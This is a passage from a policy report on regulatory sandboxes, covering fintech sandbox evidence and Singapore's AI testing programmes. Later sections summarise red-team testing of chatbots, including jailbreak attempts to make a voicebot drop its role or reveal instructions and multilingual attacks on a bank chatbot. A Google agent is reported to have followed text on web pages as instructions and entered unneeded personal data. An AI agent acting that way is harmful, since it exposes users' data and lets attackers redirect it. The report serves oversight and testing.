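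In a master's thesis, *Shopping for Convenience?*, Ojeda Plasencia (2023) found no significant effect of sandboxes on fintech funding in the European Economic Area (EEA) between 2013 and 2021, but did find a delayed relationship between funding and the tax treatment of research spending. The thesis used limited controls, but its setting is relevant to small states. A firm licensed in one EEA country can often serve customers in the others, so a sandbox may be a minor factor among the many that affect where it locates. *Business and Regulatory Responses to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares first-time venture investment in fintech across twelve jurisdictions, but its data stop in 2016, when the earliest sandboxes had barely opened.

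South Korea publishes totals instead of comparisons, so its figures don't show what firms would have raised without the sandbox. The Financial Services Commission's *Overview of Financial Regulatory Sandbox* (2020) counted 136.4 billion won of new venture capital in 16 firms and 380 new jobs in 38 firms. By 2025 the country's chamber of commerce credited 518 approved cases with 250 billion won of investment, according to Asia Economy. Koo's *4 Years of Regulatory Sandbox Attracting 10.5 Trillion KRW Investment* reports the government's own tally of 10.5 trillion won from 860 cases across all sectors, about 25 times as much per case as the chamber's figure. The two tallies cover different programmes and years, but so large a gap suggests that they also count different things as investment.

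### What investment doesn't measure

None of these studies measured whether customers lost money, products failed or the financial system became more stable. In 2020, Cornelli and colleagues judged it too early to assess effects on consumers or stability, and they warned that their results did not show that sandboxes were good for society overall.

Better survival isn't evidence of safety either, because a lender can survive for years by charging fees that its customers don't understand. Patents show that a firm has invented something, but they don't measure how the invention affects the people who use it. More capital also lets a firm reach more customers sooner, which is good if the product is sound but increases the harm if it isn't.

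The certification effect does not protect customers by itself either, since most of the FCA's entry criteria concern matters other than safety. Admission does not prove that a product is safe, and a firm that encourages investors to think so comes close to riskwashing.

Researchers could study harm with the methods they have already used to study investment. They could match sandbox firms with similar outsiders and compare complaints per thousand customers, compensation paid and enforcement action over the following five years. If sandbox firms did better after entry and not only before it, that would suggest supervision had made them safer. Regulators hold much of this information, but they would have to collect it in the same way for both groups.

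### A state without London's investors

Between 2010 and 2019, British firms raised about 18% of the money invested in fintech start-ups worldwide. The FCA's sandbox therefore opened in a place that already had investors, lawyers and a steady supply of new firms. The World Bank's *Four years and counting* concluded that a sandbox generally needs a mature local start-up scene to work, although foreign firms can sometimes make up for the lack of one. *Regulatory sandbox as a frontier for innovation and sustainability*, a review of 40 articles, found sandboxes effective in countries that already had a lot of fintech activity.

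The British results give small states one reason for hope, because much of the new money came from abroad. A start-up doesn't need a wealthy local investor if a foreign one trusts the regulator. But the FCA supervises one of the world's largest financial centres, and investors already know it. A new sandbox in a small state would have to earn their trust, and it can't do so by admitting nearly everyone who applies, though with one or two applicants a year it may have little choice.

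Help from case officers should transfer more easily. In any country, a founder with no legal training benefits from a clear answer about the rules, and giving one takes fewer staff than running a test. The World Bank reports that some policymakers say innovation offices have supported many more fintech firms than sandboxes and accelerators combined.

Sandboxes help fintech start-ups attract investment partly by reducing the risk that they won't get a licence. An AI start-up in a state with no AI law doesn't face that risk, so admission to a sandbox mainly gives investors the regulator's judgement of the product. That judgement is of little use unless the regulator has staff who can examine an AI system.

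Even a real effect could be small in dollar terms. *Funding for fintechs* puts average fintech investment at 0.06% of GDP. In a $10 billion economy, that is $6 million a year, and a 75% increase would add $4.5 million. One ordinary funding round can be larger than that, so the yearly total would vary widely for reasons unrelated to the sandbox.

The state could not reliably measure the effect on its own firms either. A study needs about 1,150 quarterly observations in each group to detect, by the usual statistical standards, a rise in the quarterly chance of raising money from 6.1% to 9.2%. A sandbox that admitted two firms a year, as Singapore's has, and followed each for two years would take about 70 years to collect that many.

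## What financial regulators learned

Extra investment helps the firms that receive it, but sandboxes benefit everyone else mainly by making the regulator better informed. In theory, a test produces data, the regulator's staff interpret the data and change a rule or a way of supervising, and other firms, regulators and customers find out. If the process stops early, the knowledge stays with one firm or one case officer.

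A regulator can learn different things from the same test. When a firm tests a chatbot that advises people in debt, the regulator may discover that its rules don't make clear whether the chatbot's answers count as financial advice. It may learn how the business works, for example that lenders pay the firm for each customer it sends them. Or it may find out how many users follow the advice and end up worse off. Regulators have published a good deal about unclear rules and business models, but much less about harm.

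### What the FCA counted as success

The FCA assessed its own sandbox in October 2017, after the first year. The sandbox aimed to bring products to market faster and more cheaply, help firms raise money, get more products tested, and build in consumer safeguards. As Allen points out, the first three aims mainly benefit the firms.

The FCA mostly measured progress in the same terms. Three-quarters of the firms in the first cohort completed their tests, and most of those with a restricted licence later got a full one. On consumer protection, the FCA reported that it had designed extra safeguards with firms and that one firm had successfully used its exit plan. That firm ended its test because too few customers signed up, so the episode doesn't show whether the plan would have protected customers from a harmful product.

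The FCA learned about obstacles facing new firms. Banks refused accounts to some sandbox firms, especially those using distributed ledgers or offering payments, and individual banks applied their own criteria inconsistently. Start-ups that wanted to underwrite insurance often couldn't meet the requirements for becoming an insurer, but they could sell policies backed by an established company instead. These findings are useful, but firms ran into both problems while preparing their tests, before any customer had used the product. The FCA said it would use what it learned in supervision and policymaking, but it didn't name any rule it had changed.

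The FCA's sandbox tests of automated advice could have shown how safe that advice was. In one test, an experienced debt adviser was present when the customer received the advice and could correct it first. The firm could then use the corrections to improve its algorithm. The share of recommendations the adviser corrected would have given an error rate, and sorting the corrections by seriousness would have shown how much harm the errors could do. The FCA published neither, so outsiders can't tell whether the adviser corrected one recommendation in five or one in five hundred.

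Later reviews still focused on firms. According to the FCA's *The Impact and Effectiveness of Innovate* (2019), about 80% of the firms that had tested successfully were still operating, and start-ups from the first cohort had raised £135 million. The FCA acknowledged that some effects were hard to measure and might take years to appear. It planned to collect more information to compare the firms it supported with similar firms it didn't. The FCA's *10 Year Anniversary* review again cites fundraising and reports that eight in ten firms considered the FCA's services useful.

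### Rules that changed after a test

The strongest evidence that sandboxes affect regulation comes from outside Britain. The World Bank and the Consultative Group to Assist the Poor, a partnership that works on access to finance, surveyed regulators, and about half reported that live tests had led to a change in regulation. About 85% said their sandbox had helped them judge whether their rules were suitable, and 73% said it had improved their understanding of fintech. These are regulators' opinions of their own programmes, but some can point to specific changes.

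Malaysia's central bank used its sandbox to find out whether financial firms could check a new customer's identity remotely, which would most help customers who lived far from a branch. It let four firms test their systems, and in December 2019 it published draft requirements for the whole industry.

Kenya's Capital Markets Authority built rule-making into its sandbox. When a firm finishes testing, the authority can license it under existing rules or let it operate until new ones are ready. One participant, Pezesha, tested a website where investors lend to small businesses, and the authority drew on the test to write guidelines for this kind of crowdfunding.

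Thailand's central bank admitted eight financial institutions in 2017 to test a standard QR code for payments. Five completed the test and were allowed to offer the service to the public. By the end of 2019, more than 3.7 million merchants accepted QR payments, compared with 140,000 that accepted cards. The World Bank notes that this success depended on an existing national payment system.

Dubai's financial regulator studied how Sarwa, an online investment adviser, ran its business under a restricted licence, developed suitable rules while the firm was still testing, and then gave it a full licence. This was quick, but a regulator that writes rules around one firm may make that firm's way of working the standard for its competitors.

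In these cases, regulators turned what they learned into a rule or a common standard that also applied to firms outside the sandbox. But the World Bank doesn't report the test results that persuaded them. To set a limit for remote identity checks, a regulator needs to know how often the system accepts an impostor and how often it rejects a genuine customer, because tightening the check usually lowers the first rate and raises the second. Without these figures, a regulator in another country can copy Malaysia's rules but can't judge whether they are strict enough.

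Some governments focused on results other than rule changes. South Korea counted jobs, investment and firms expanding abroad in both the first evaluation of its financial sandbox and its later tallies.

### Would talking to firms have been enough?

A rule change that follows a sandbox test might have happened without it. The World Bank warns that policymakers often credited such changes to open discussion between regulators and firms, and to the guidance firms received. It found the sandbox's effect difficult to separate from that of other contact. In the countries it surveyed, most contact between regulators and firms took place outside the sandbox.

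Germany's financial supervisors have no sandbox, but they hold open consultation days where start-ups can ask how the rules apply to them. After talking to these firms, the supervisors adjusted how they applied some rules, including those on the qualifications company directors need. Promoting competition is not a main part of their legal mandate, and they worried that admitting firms to a sandbox could create conflicts of interest.

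A live test is most useful for questions that depend on how people behave, such as whether borrowers understand a warning or whether customers keep checking a chatbot's answers after the first week. An advice desk can settle a legal question without a live test, and a laboratory test with sample documents could supply much of the data needed to find out whether software can detect a forged identity card.

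In a small market, a sandbox may teach a regulator a lot about one company. Riha, a Rwandan mobile payments firm that uses AI, had been in the central bank's sandbox for almost two years by 2020 and was the only firm there. The bank required it to set up as a separate company, hire a finance director and a chief executive other than its founder, and appoint an auditor. Riha's managing director praised the bank's staff for admitting when they didn't understand the technology. The bank said it had become better able to judge whether its rules were suitable, but it was still unclear whether Riha would need a new kind of licence.

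When New Zealand's Financial Markets Authority (FMA) chose the firms for its more recent pilot, it expected to find gaps in customer protection and to better understand new technology, according to *Six fintech firms selected for FMA's regulatory sandbox pilot*, an article in MPA, a trade magazine for mortgage brokers. Chmiel (2026) reports in *Frustration With Uncertainty, Cost* that the FMA chose six of 24 applicants and that only one of the six is publicly known to have reached the market.

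The FMA's *Supporting Innovation In New Zealand's Financial Markets* (2026) says the pilot improved the regulator's understanding of the challenges innovators face and how to reduce "regulatory friction". Although it had only six firms, the pilot showed that some businesses didn't fit the existing rules. One open question was how Māori businesses that follow tikanga, or customary practice, fit into financial markets law (MPA's *From sandbox to market*). The FMA (2026) plans a restricted "on-ramp" licence, with limits it can remove as a firm grows.

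### The few numbers about harm

The World Bank wrote in 2020 that no jurisdiction had recorded a consumer complaint against a sandbox firm, but this may only mean that nobody was counting. A survey by the World Bank and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that sandboxes had supported 180 firms. If only 100 of those had tested products, with 300 customers each, and just one customer in a thousand had complained, there would have been about 30 complaints. The World Bank itself advised supervisors to be alert to this possibility and suggested surveying customers after tests.

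PrivyID, a digital signature company, entered the Indonesian central bank's sandbox to replace handwritten signatures on credit card applications. In one year, it and its partners processed more than 50,000 applications, and approval times fell from three to five days to just 15 minutes. The World Bank reports that when PrivyID left the sandbox in August 2020, it had completed all its tests without a signature or application failure.

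If the 50,000 applications were all part of the test and each was equally likely to fail, the true failure rate is probably below 0.006%, or about one in 17,000. This is much stronger evidence than 300 customers could give, but it depends on what counts as a failure. Some customers couldn't find the message containing their signing link, so PrivyID added facial recognition as another way to sign. Anyone who gave up at that stage experienced a kind of failure, even if no signature went wrong. The bank might not discover a forged signature until it tried to collect the debt, possibly after the test had ended. The World Bank presents the case among firms' reactions to sandboxes and doesn't include the test data.

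Upstart, an online lender in the United States, uses machine learning and information such as education and employment history to decide who gets a loan. Its regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, had the same applications assessed with both Upstart's model and traditional methods. Upstart's model approved 27% more borrowers, at interest rates 16% lower. The World Bank describes this as a sandbox case, although the legal instrument was a no-action letter, a promise not to enforce.

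Running two methods on the same applications is a good design, because differences between the applicants can't explain the result. It also suits AI, since a regulator can compare a new model with an old one before the new one affects anybody. But a model that approves more people may lend to some who can't repay, and it can treat one ethnic group worse even if it approves more people overall. The World Bank says that defaults stayed under control and that the tests eased the bureau's worries about bias, but it gives no default rate and no figures by group.

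### The risks that Canada's regulators missed

Supporters also hope that sandboxes will help regulators notice new risks early, but Canada's experience with cryptocurrency trading platforms suggests that this is harder than learning how often a familiar harm occurs. Many investors use these platforms to trade and store cryptoassets. *Sandbox Fictions* (Sarro, 2025) examines how Canadian securities regulators developed their approach to the platforms largely through a sandbox.

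The regulators reduced the most serious risk to customers, that a platform's managers would steal their assets or fail to keep them safe. The collapses of the Canadian platform QuadrigaCX in 2019 and of FTX in 2022 showed how serious this risk could be. But Sarro found that the regulators rarely anticipated new risks and tended to act only when a risk resembled one they already knew from traditional securities, or when customers had suffered enough harm to draw public attention to the regulators' inaction.

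One likely reason is that a test plan mostly covers the questions somebody thought to ask. A securities regulator knows to ask who holds the customers' assets, because it asks brokers the same thing. A regulator with experience of privacy law will probably ask an AI company what happens to personal data. It is less likely to ask whether nurses stop checking an AI system's suggestions once they get used to it, unless it employs somebody who has seen that happen. A sandbox lets the regulator's staff watch the product more closely, but they still have to recognise the problems they see.

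Sarro's finding weakens the claim that close supervision of a few firms will make a regulator more farsighted. It doesn't show that Canada would have done better without a sandbox, because regulators without sandboxes often wait for a scandal too. The sandbox also became hard to distinguish from ordinary regulation, because the platforms kept operating under individual waivers long after they had nominally left it.

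### Who else finds out

A regulator can pass on what it has learned to more firms through rules and published guidance than through a condition in one firm's licence. In Canada, according to Sarro, the terms of the waivers sometimes differed from platform to platform, and the regulators gave no public explanation. A new platform could not tell from those differences which safeguards mattered, or why.

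Allen argues that officials who want the firms in their own sandbox to succeed may be reluctant to share information with agencies running similar tests. She points to the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators had failed to discuss risks that cut across their areas.

Lessons from failed tests are especially easy to lose. In the FCA's first two cohorts, nine of the 50 accepted firms never began testing, and the FCA explained some of the reasons in general terms. A company has little reason to publish the details of its own failure, even if they could keep another company from repeating the mistake. The regulator could publish an anonymous account instead, but in a small state with two participants, everybody in the industry might guess which company it described.

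### The case for learning by contact

Supporters reply that sandboxes should be compared with a regulator that first hears about new products when something goes wrong. Wolf-Georg Ringe, a law professor, made this case for AI in 2023, in a passage that Allen quotes. Ringe argued that a sandbox lets regulators and companies identify risks together in a controlled setting, and that regulators can adapt it much faster than a law. His example was the EU's AI Act, which the Commission had drafted before ChatGPT existed and which he thought was already partly out of date.

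Lawmakers added rules for general-purpose AI models before they adopted the Act, so legislation can adapt to some extent. But amending a law is slow, and a supervisor who already knows what companies are building can give useful advice in the meantime. In the earlier *Sandbox Boundaries* (2019), Allen accepted part of this argument, allowing that relaxing consumer protection might be justifiable if regulators learned from working with innovators.

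Other researchers who favour close contact with innovators put less weight on the sandbox itself. A 2020 article by Ross Buckley, Dirk Zetzsche and co-authors, which Allen also cites, says that regulators who want to promote innovation must make staff available to advise start-ups and, where necessary, grant individual waivers, and that a sandbox without those staff won't achieve much. The OECD's 2023 paper on AI sandboxes makes a similar point about expertise and also calls for cooperation between countries. The researchers agree that regulators learn from contact with innovators, but an advice desk also provides that contact, and Allen thinks much of the learning probably happens there.

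Supporters can also fairly say that learning is hard to count. A supervisor who has spent six months with a lending algorithm may ask better questions of the next company, but that won't show up in any statistic. The World Bank makes the same point about changes in policymakers' attitudes. Regulators may also know more than they publish, since they promise firms confidentiality, so the shortage of public evidence about harm doesn't prove that they learned nothing about it. But regulators can count complaints, refunds, errors and losses, and publish the totals without revealing trade secrets.

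### A fair way to measure learning

Before each test, a regulator could write down what it wants to know and what answer it expects. The World Bank recommends starting with the policy question each applicant raises, such as whether crypto exchanges pose undue risks to consumers. Its sample indicators for running a sandbox include the number of applicants, the time they take to reach the market and the investment they receive. They omit complaints and losses, although the World Bank suggests elsewhere that regulators should use complaints data.

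Suppose a regulator expects a debt chatbot to give wrong advice 2% of the time and decides in advance not to allow a full launch if the rate is above 5%. It then has qualified advisers check 400 randomly chosen answers, and 36 are wrong. The measured error rate is 9%, and the true rate is probably between 6% and 12%. The regulator has learned that its expectation was wrong and has a reason to delay the launch. If only eight answers had been wrong, matching the expected rate, the regulator would still have learned something, because it would have evidence for what it had only assumed.

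Missouri's sandbox statute already requires some of the necessary reporting. The text published by Counsel Stack, a legal database, calls for quarterly reports that include consumer complaints. Within 30 days of leaving, a participant must also report any incidents of harm, legal action against it and complaints to government agencies. A firm that doesn't submit this report can't take part again, and neither can any company that later employs one of its leaders. To calculate rates of complaints and harm, officials would also need the number of customers and transactions in each test. They would also have to ask customers directly, because people don't always know that they have been harmed or where to complain.

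Reporting should continue after the test ends. Loans can take years to go bad, and an AI system may behave differently when its supplier replaces the underlying model. Sarro asks what procedures exist to monitor products after they leave a sandbox, and when regulators should have to replace individual waivers with general rules. For monitoring, a regulator could follow every participant for a fixed period and publish all the results, including those of participants that closed. Otherwise, the record will mostly cover firms that did well.

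To find out whether the sandbox was worth having, the regulator would need to compare it with cheaper ways of learning. Before each live test, it could record what its advice desk, ordinary inspections and laboratory tests had found about the product, and afterwards list what the live test added. In a small state with one or two tests a year, an official could do this in a few pages per test.

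## What Singapore's AI testing programmes test and what they found

Financial regulators have published little about how they tested particular products. Singapore publishes detailed methods for testing AI but seldom publishes the results. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates telecoms and media and promotes the digital economy, has taken part in four AI testing programmes since 2023. It runs most of them with its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation. The programmes are separate from the fintech sandboxes that MAS runs.

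| Programme | What goes in | Who tests | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI Evaluation Sandbox (2023) | AI models and products | Developers, users and testing firms | Experience with a shared catalogue of test methods |
| Global AI Assurance Pilot (February to May 2025) | 17 finished applications | 16 outside firms | 17 case studies, a report and a draft testing guide |
| Global AI Assurance Sandbox (since July 2025) | 13 more applications by May 2026 | Outside firms | 13 more case studies |
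| AI Agents Sandbox (from August 2025, for about four months) | A Google AI agent in three government uses | Google and three government agencies | A joint report in May 2026 |

The two assurance programmes relax no law, so a company has the same legal duties during a test as before it.

### Why Singapore tests finished products

The Generative AI Evaluation Sandbox dealt with AI that produces text, images or other content. Most of the available tests measured general-purpose models, and few measured the products companies built on them. The pilot that followed in 2025 tested only the products.

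AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* gives two reasons for this choice. The first is context, because a hospital can tolerate far fewer invented facts than a staff helpdesk can. The second is complexity, because a finished application connects a model to databases, search tools and filters, and each of these can fail.

Testing applications also suits a small state, because a hospital or bank can give a tester access to its own application without asking the developer of the underlying model. Singapore evaluates frontier models separately, in joint tests with other countries' AI safety institutes, as Singapore AISI's *Evaluation Report on "Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains"* describes.

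To enter the pilot, an application had to use a large language model (LLM) or a similar model that also handles images or sound. It had to be live or on its way to launch, and an outside firm had to test it. Testing took place in March and April 2025. Twelve of the 17 applications served an organisation's own staff and the other five served outsiders. In 12 of the 17, a person remained involved in the process.

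Ready-made test sets were of little use except for checking whether public chatbots produced offensive or dangerous content, so most testers had to write their own questions for each application. They mostly had people mark the answers or had a second LLM score them against written criteria. LLM scoring is cheap and fast but can be wrong, so AI Verify Foundation recommends checking it against human experts.

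### A hospital's report summariser

Changi General Hospital, a large public hospital, had built an application that summarises colonoscopy and tissue laboratory reports and recommends when the patient should come back. It follows American guidelines that base the timing on facts such as the number and size of the polyps. An error could bring a patient back too late. The hospital eventually wanted to use the summaries without staff checking each one, but it doubted the automatic score it had been using to judge their quality.

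SoftServe, a consulting company, tested the application on about 100 anonymised past reports for which medical experts had supplied the correct answers. The hospital changed its prompt slightly so that the application listed eight key facts in a fixed format. SoftServe's scripts then compared the facts and the recommendation with the experts' answers. SoftServe also wrote the guidelines as computer code to check whether each recommendation followed from the facts the application had extracted.

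The error rates are confidential, but AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) reports that the application sometimes gave the right recommendation after getting a fact wrong, because several criteria can lead to the same advice. A test that checked only the final recommendation would have missed those errors, and the same mistake could have changed the advice for another patient.

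The foundation also reports that extracting facts one at a time appeared significantly more accurate than extracting all eight together. This result is hard to interpret because, from its description, the foundation seems to have used the facts extracted one at a time as the reference answers, which would make them more accurate by definition.

A hundred reports is a small sample for a tool that might run without human checks. Even if the application had made no mistakes on them, its true error rate could have been as high as 3%, by the rule of thumb used earlier for sandbox customers. The foundation accepts that 100 documents couldn't capture the variety of real reports.

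The work took about 30 hours. The foundation suggests improvements, such as showing the source sentence for each fact, but it reports no change to the application beyond the new output format. The hospital returned for the later sandbox with a different product, a chatbot that helps junior doctors look up clinical guidelines.

### A simulated patient

The second case is a voicebot that was repaired and retested. The medical school at Nanyang Technological University uses it to play a patient, so that students can practise asking questions and showing empathy. The school worried that the voicebot might give unrealistic or inappropriate answers, reveal confidential material, serve some students worse than others, or be tricked by students.

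Knovel Engineering, a Singapore consultancy, wrote all the test material. Its staff asked the voicebot the same 29 clinical questions in warm, neutral and curt voices, first in English and then in Chinese, for a total of 174 questions. In other tests, they made false suggestions about the patient's history to see whether the voicebot would accept them, and tried to make it drop its role or reveal its instructions. People reviewed all the answers, and Knovel repeated its tests after the school made changes.

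AI Verify Foundation's *MBBS Clinical Chatbot (Voicebot)* reports that the simulated patient behaved the same way whether the student was kind or dismissive. That is a serious weakness in a tool for teaching empathy, but an ordinary safety test would not detect it.

The voicebot resisted manipulation better after the school's fixes, but it became less stable when handling two languages. The school could have launched it without noticing this new fault if Knovel had tested only once or retested only the original problem. The foundation doesn't describe the fixes or say how many answers passed in either round. Knovel spent 30 days on the project because its staff tested many of the combinations by hand. The school spent about a week.

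### Weaker protection outside English

The most informative published findings come from the technology arm of Kasikornbank, a large Thai bank. Its internal chatbot answers employees' questions about insurance and benefits, and is supposed to give facts but not advice. Vulcan, a security firm, created 1,276 test cases by combining 11 threats with 29 attack techniques and four forms of language: Thai, English, a mixture of the two, and Thai written in the Roman alphabet.

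AI Verify Foundation's *Jingjai* reports that attacks on a chatbot succeeded slightly more often in Thai than in English. They succeeded less often in Romanised Thai, but only because the chatbot didn't understand the questions well, so the lower rate was not a sign of safety. The chatbot handled well-known sensitive topics, such as insults to the monarchy, but it showed bias against people from rural Thailand. In one test in Thai, it named particular shares to buy.

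The sample was limited and "slightly more often" is vague, but a separate exercise supports the main finding. In January 2026, IMDA had experts from 14 Asia-Pacific countries attack a set of AI applications. GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026) reports that the applications were far more secure in English than in Southeast Asian languages.

Others can use this safety knowledge because it describes a condition under which products fail. A bank in Vietnam could check for the same weakness without joining a Singaporean programme. The foundation doesn't report what the Thai bank changed.

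### How safe is safe enough?

Testers found it easier to produce scores than to decide which scores were acceptable. PRISM Eval, a French firm, sent about 27,000 hostile prompts to the Changi Airport chatbot. An LLM judge rated each reply from −2, a complete refusal, to +4, full compliance with detailed harmful information, and any reply that scored 3 or more counted as a failure. AI Verify Foundation's *AskMax* (2025) explains that there is no accepted standard for how robust a public chatbot should be, so the airport had to judge the results against its own expectations.

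Average scores can also obscure serious failures. AIDX, a Singapore testing firm, ran about 500 standard and 700 synthetic test cases on a public health chatbot and marked the answers from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). AI Verify Foundation's *HealthHub AI Conversational Assistant* (2025) warns that a score of 4.9 could still hide critical risks. For example, the average would be 4.9 if 975 of 1,000 answers scored 5 and the other 25 scored 1.

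One tester, Asenion, treated any failure as decisive instead of averaging results. It tested Savos, a recruitment product that includes an AI interviewer working without human supervision. For each type of risk, Asenion stopped at the first successful attack. If no attack succeeded, it continued until it could say with 95% confidence that the failure rate was 1% or less (AI Verify Foundation's *SAVOS, the Agentic AI Hiring Ally*). That takes 299 unsuccessful attacks in a row, because a system with a 1% failure rate would have only about a 5% chance of resisting them all.

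This rule sets a clear standard but gives little information about a product that fails it. After one early successful attack, the tester knows that the weakness exists but not whether it would appear once in ten attempts or once in 200. The 1% limit also applies only to the kinds of attack the tester tried, and ordinary users may cause problems in other ways.

AIDX tested a job-matching tool on JobStreet, a recruitment site, using a strong method with important gaps. It invented job-seekers, copied their profiles and changed only one detail to suggest, for instance, a different race or gender. Any consistent difference in the tool's response would be due to that detail. AIDX used about 5,000 profiles to test for bias, but did not test for bias by age, marital status or disability, which Singapore's fair employment guidelines cover. It also depended on JobStreet's owner, SEEK, to pair the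 profiles with job adverts and send back the tool's responses. AI Verify Foundation's *Job Matching with Personalised Insights* gives no scores.

### What the permanent sandbox keeps private

IMDA turned the pilot into the Global AI Assurance Sandbox in July 2025. It extended the tests to AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions, and to risks such as data leakage (Techgoondu's *Singapore expands AI assurance pilot to test AI agents, prompt injections* (2025)). The AI Verify Foundation explains that after a company applies, the foundation and IMDA introduce it to testing firms, and the company negotiates with the one it prefers. The two then have three months to finish the test and write a case study.

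An application must also add something new to what IMDA and the foundation already know. Like the novelty tests in fintech sandboxes, this requirement makes it harder to learn how common a fault is. If a tester finds a fault in one customer-service chatbot, the best way to find out would be to test twenty similar chatbots, but most of those would add too little to qualify.

Under the rules in AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), the results stay between the company and its tester unless either asks to share them with IMDA or another regulator. Other Singaporean regulators may observe, but a participant can refuse. The case study describes the risks, methods and difficulties, but doesn't have to include the results.

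These rules make the programme easier to join, since a company can look for faults without giving a regulator evidence against it. But IMDA learns less than Britain's FCA, which requires firms to report their findings when they leave its sandbox. IMDA can see well how companies test AI but may not learn how safe their products are.

### Google's agent in government services

In the AI Agents Sandbox, the Cyber Security Agency (CSA), the government's technology agency and IMDA worked with Google to test computer-use agents on the government's own services. These agents operate websites by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing. Google supplied the agent and helped report on it. The project began in August 2025, when the government was also making another Google agent product available to selected officials, as GovInsider's *Singapore government first in Asia to deploy agentic AI* reported.

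The partners tried three uses. In the first, the agent checked government websites and identified faults that the partners had planted, including dead pages and filler text. Planting the faults was a sound design because the testers knew the right answers in advance, but CSA's *AI Agents* (2026) doesn't report how many faults they planted.

In the second use, the agent tested the safety of chatbots by entering prompts in several languages and formats. It entered them with almost complete accuracy, according to Fintech News Singapore's *Singapore AI Agents Sandbox reveals efficiency gains but also significant risks*. That shows it could do the repetitive part of the work, but judging the chatbots' replies is a separate and harder task. The model's own content filters interrupted early tests by blocking some of the harmful prompts that the testers needed to send.

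The third use carried the most risk. The agent helped people apply for social assistance and could spot missing or inconsistent information. But in a significant number of cases it entered personal details that the form didn't need. It also sometimes treated text on a page as an instruction and went to another, potentially malicious website. Attackers can exploit this by hiding commands in a web page, a technique known as indirect prompt injection. Since the agent works from screenshots, it may also capture any personal data on the screen.

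CSA concluded, among other things, that a person should approve an agent's high-risk actions beforehand, but that review can come later when a mistake is reversible. The report gives other governments a useful list of things that can go wrong. It is less useful for deciding whether to let an agent handle benefit claims, because "a significant number" could mean one application in ten or one in two.

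### From tests to guidance

The pilot first produced a testing guide called the Starter Kit. IMDA released a draft in May 2025 and invited comments until 25 June, The Straits Times reported. The kit covers four common risks: invented facts, undesirable content, data disclosure, and vulnerability to hostile prompts. Following it is voluntary, and companies can run the tests with a set of software tools called Project Moonshot.

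The kit drew on the pilot and on consultations with other practitioners, according to *Singapore releases starter kit with key insights on GenAI implementation* (Roy Choudhury, 2025). IMDA published the kit only weeks after the tests finished, so it is hard to say how much came from the tests. IMDA now asks sandbox participants which parts of the kit didn't suit their application and why, which could help it improve the kit.

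In May 2026, the government also updated its governance framework for AI agents, which is guidance too, adding new advice and examples from companies including PwC, Workday and Tencent (AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026)).

The published accounts of these programmes include no example of a binding rule that changed because of a test. By contrast, Malaysia's central bank drafted industry-wide requirements after its sandbox tests. An IMDA official told Andrews that the lessons would inform Singapore's approach to legislation, but this is only a plan (*Singapore offers potential blueprint for AI sandbox initiatives*).

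Singapore has no general AI law, so there was no obvious rule to amend. Voluntary guidance is also quicker to revise than a statute, which matters because AI changes every few months. But it mostly helps companies that already want to test, and the companies most likely to cause harm can ignore it.

### Safety, adoption or a market for testers

IMDA and the foundation say the sandbox is meant to remove testing-related obstacles to the adoption of generative AI, contribute to future testing standards, and support a viable market for AI assurance, meaning independent testing that companies pay for. Only the standards concern safety directly, and even they cover reliability in general. However, the digital ministry (MDDI) presented the pilot as a safety measure when it announced it in *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit* (2025).

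The foundation sees safety mainly as a means to adoption. It reasons that AI can greatly benefit the economy if hospitals and banks use it widely, and that they will do so only if it is reliable. A government survey in early 2026 found that 28.7% of Singaporean firms had started to adopt AI, so the government has some reason to worry about slow uptake.

The two aims usually fit together, because a hospital that corrects its summariser is both safer and more confident about using it. They conflict when results are bad, because publishing a high failure rate would warn other users but might discourage the next company from volunteering, and the confidentiality rules favour the volunteers.

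The aim of building a market has had the clearest effect on policy. Pilot participants asked for a way to accredit testing firms, and a year later the government announced one. The AI Tester Accreditation Programme, planned for launch by the third quarter of 2026, aims to build "a pipeline of competent testing firms", according to EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026). The foundation named six firms that had shown interest, all of which had already tested applications in the pilot or the sandbox.

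Accreditation could also improve safety by helping buyers identify good testers, which they can't easily do themselves. But it certifies the tester, not the product. Testers in the sandbox are also looking for customers, which gives them a reason to please the companies they test.

Some evidence suggests that a market is forming. Three organisations that took part in the pilot came back with another application, and three testing firms, AIDX, Knovel and Vulcan, carried out eight of the 13 later tests. But it is too early to call the market viable, because some testers have worked without charge and IMDA has been preparing to pay part of the fees, on conditions that include testing in Singapore.

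### Missing results

None of the seven case studies described above gives a failure rate. In another, AIDX attacked a customer-service chatbot with 680 hostile prompts, but the published chart is a "disguised illustration" of the results. AIDX also planned to delete the test data and results when the project ended (AI Verify Foundation, *Assure.ai Customer Service Chatbot*, 2025). After that, even a regulator with good reason to see them might not be able to.

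The published record also doesn't show whether any projects went unfinished. By May 2026, the AI Verify Foundation said that it had supported tests of 30 applications, and its *Case Study Compendium* (2026) lists exactly 30 case studies. Either every project reached publication or the total leaves out those that did not. The FCA disclosed how many of its early sandbox firms never began testing, and a similar figure for Singapore would show how often companies give up.

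The foundation also doesn't publish a list of products that companies withdrew or delayed after a test. Standard Chartered came closest to disclosing a delay. The bank told Andrews that its application was still at the pilot stage in autumn 2025 while it applied what it had learned, but it didn't say what the test had found.

A second hospital that wanted to summarise colonoscopy reports could therefore copy SoftServe's method almost step by step, but it would have to run the whole test itself to find out whether such a tool gets one recommendation in 20 wrong or one in 500.

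## How AI sandboxes work in the EU and elsewhere

A company that tests its product in an EU sandbox can leave with a document that counts as evidence under a binding law, the AI Act, whereas one that tests in Singapore gets a case study and some advice. The Act places its heaviest duties on the providers (developers) of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score borrowers. Before selling such a system, a provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy, human oversight and cybersecurity. The Act's sandboxes mainly help companies prepare for that assessment.

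### A duty on every member state

Article 57 of the EU AI Act requires each member state to have at least one national AI sandbox running by 2 August 2027. A state can open its own, open one jointly with other states, or join an existing one that serves its companies equally well. Joining is probably the cheapest choice for a small state with few technical staff.

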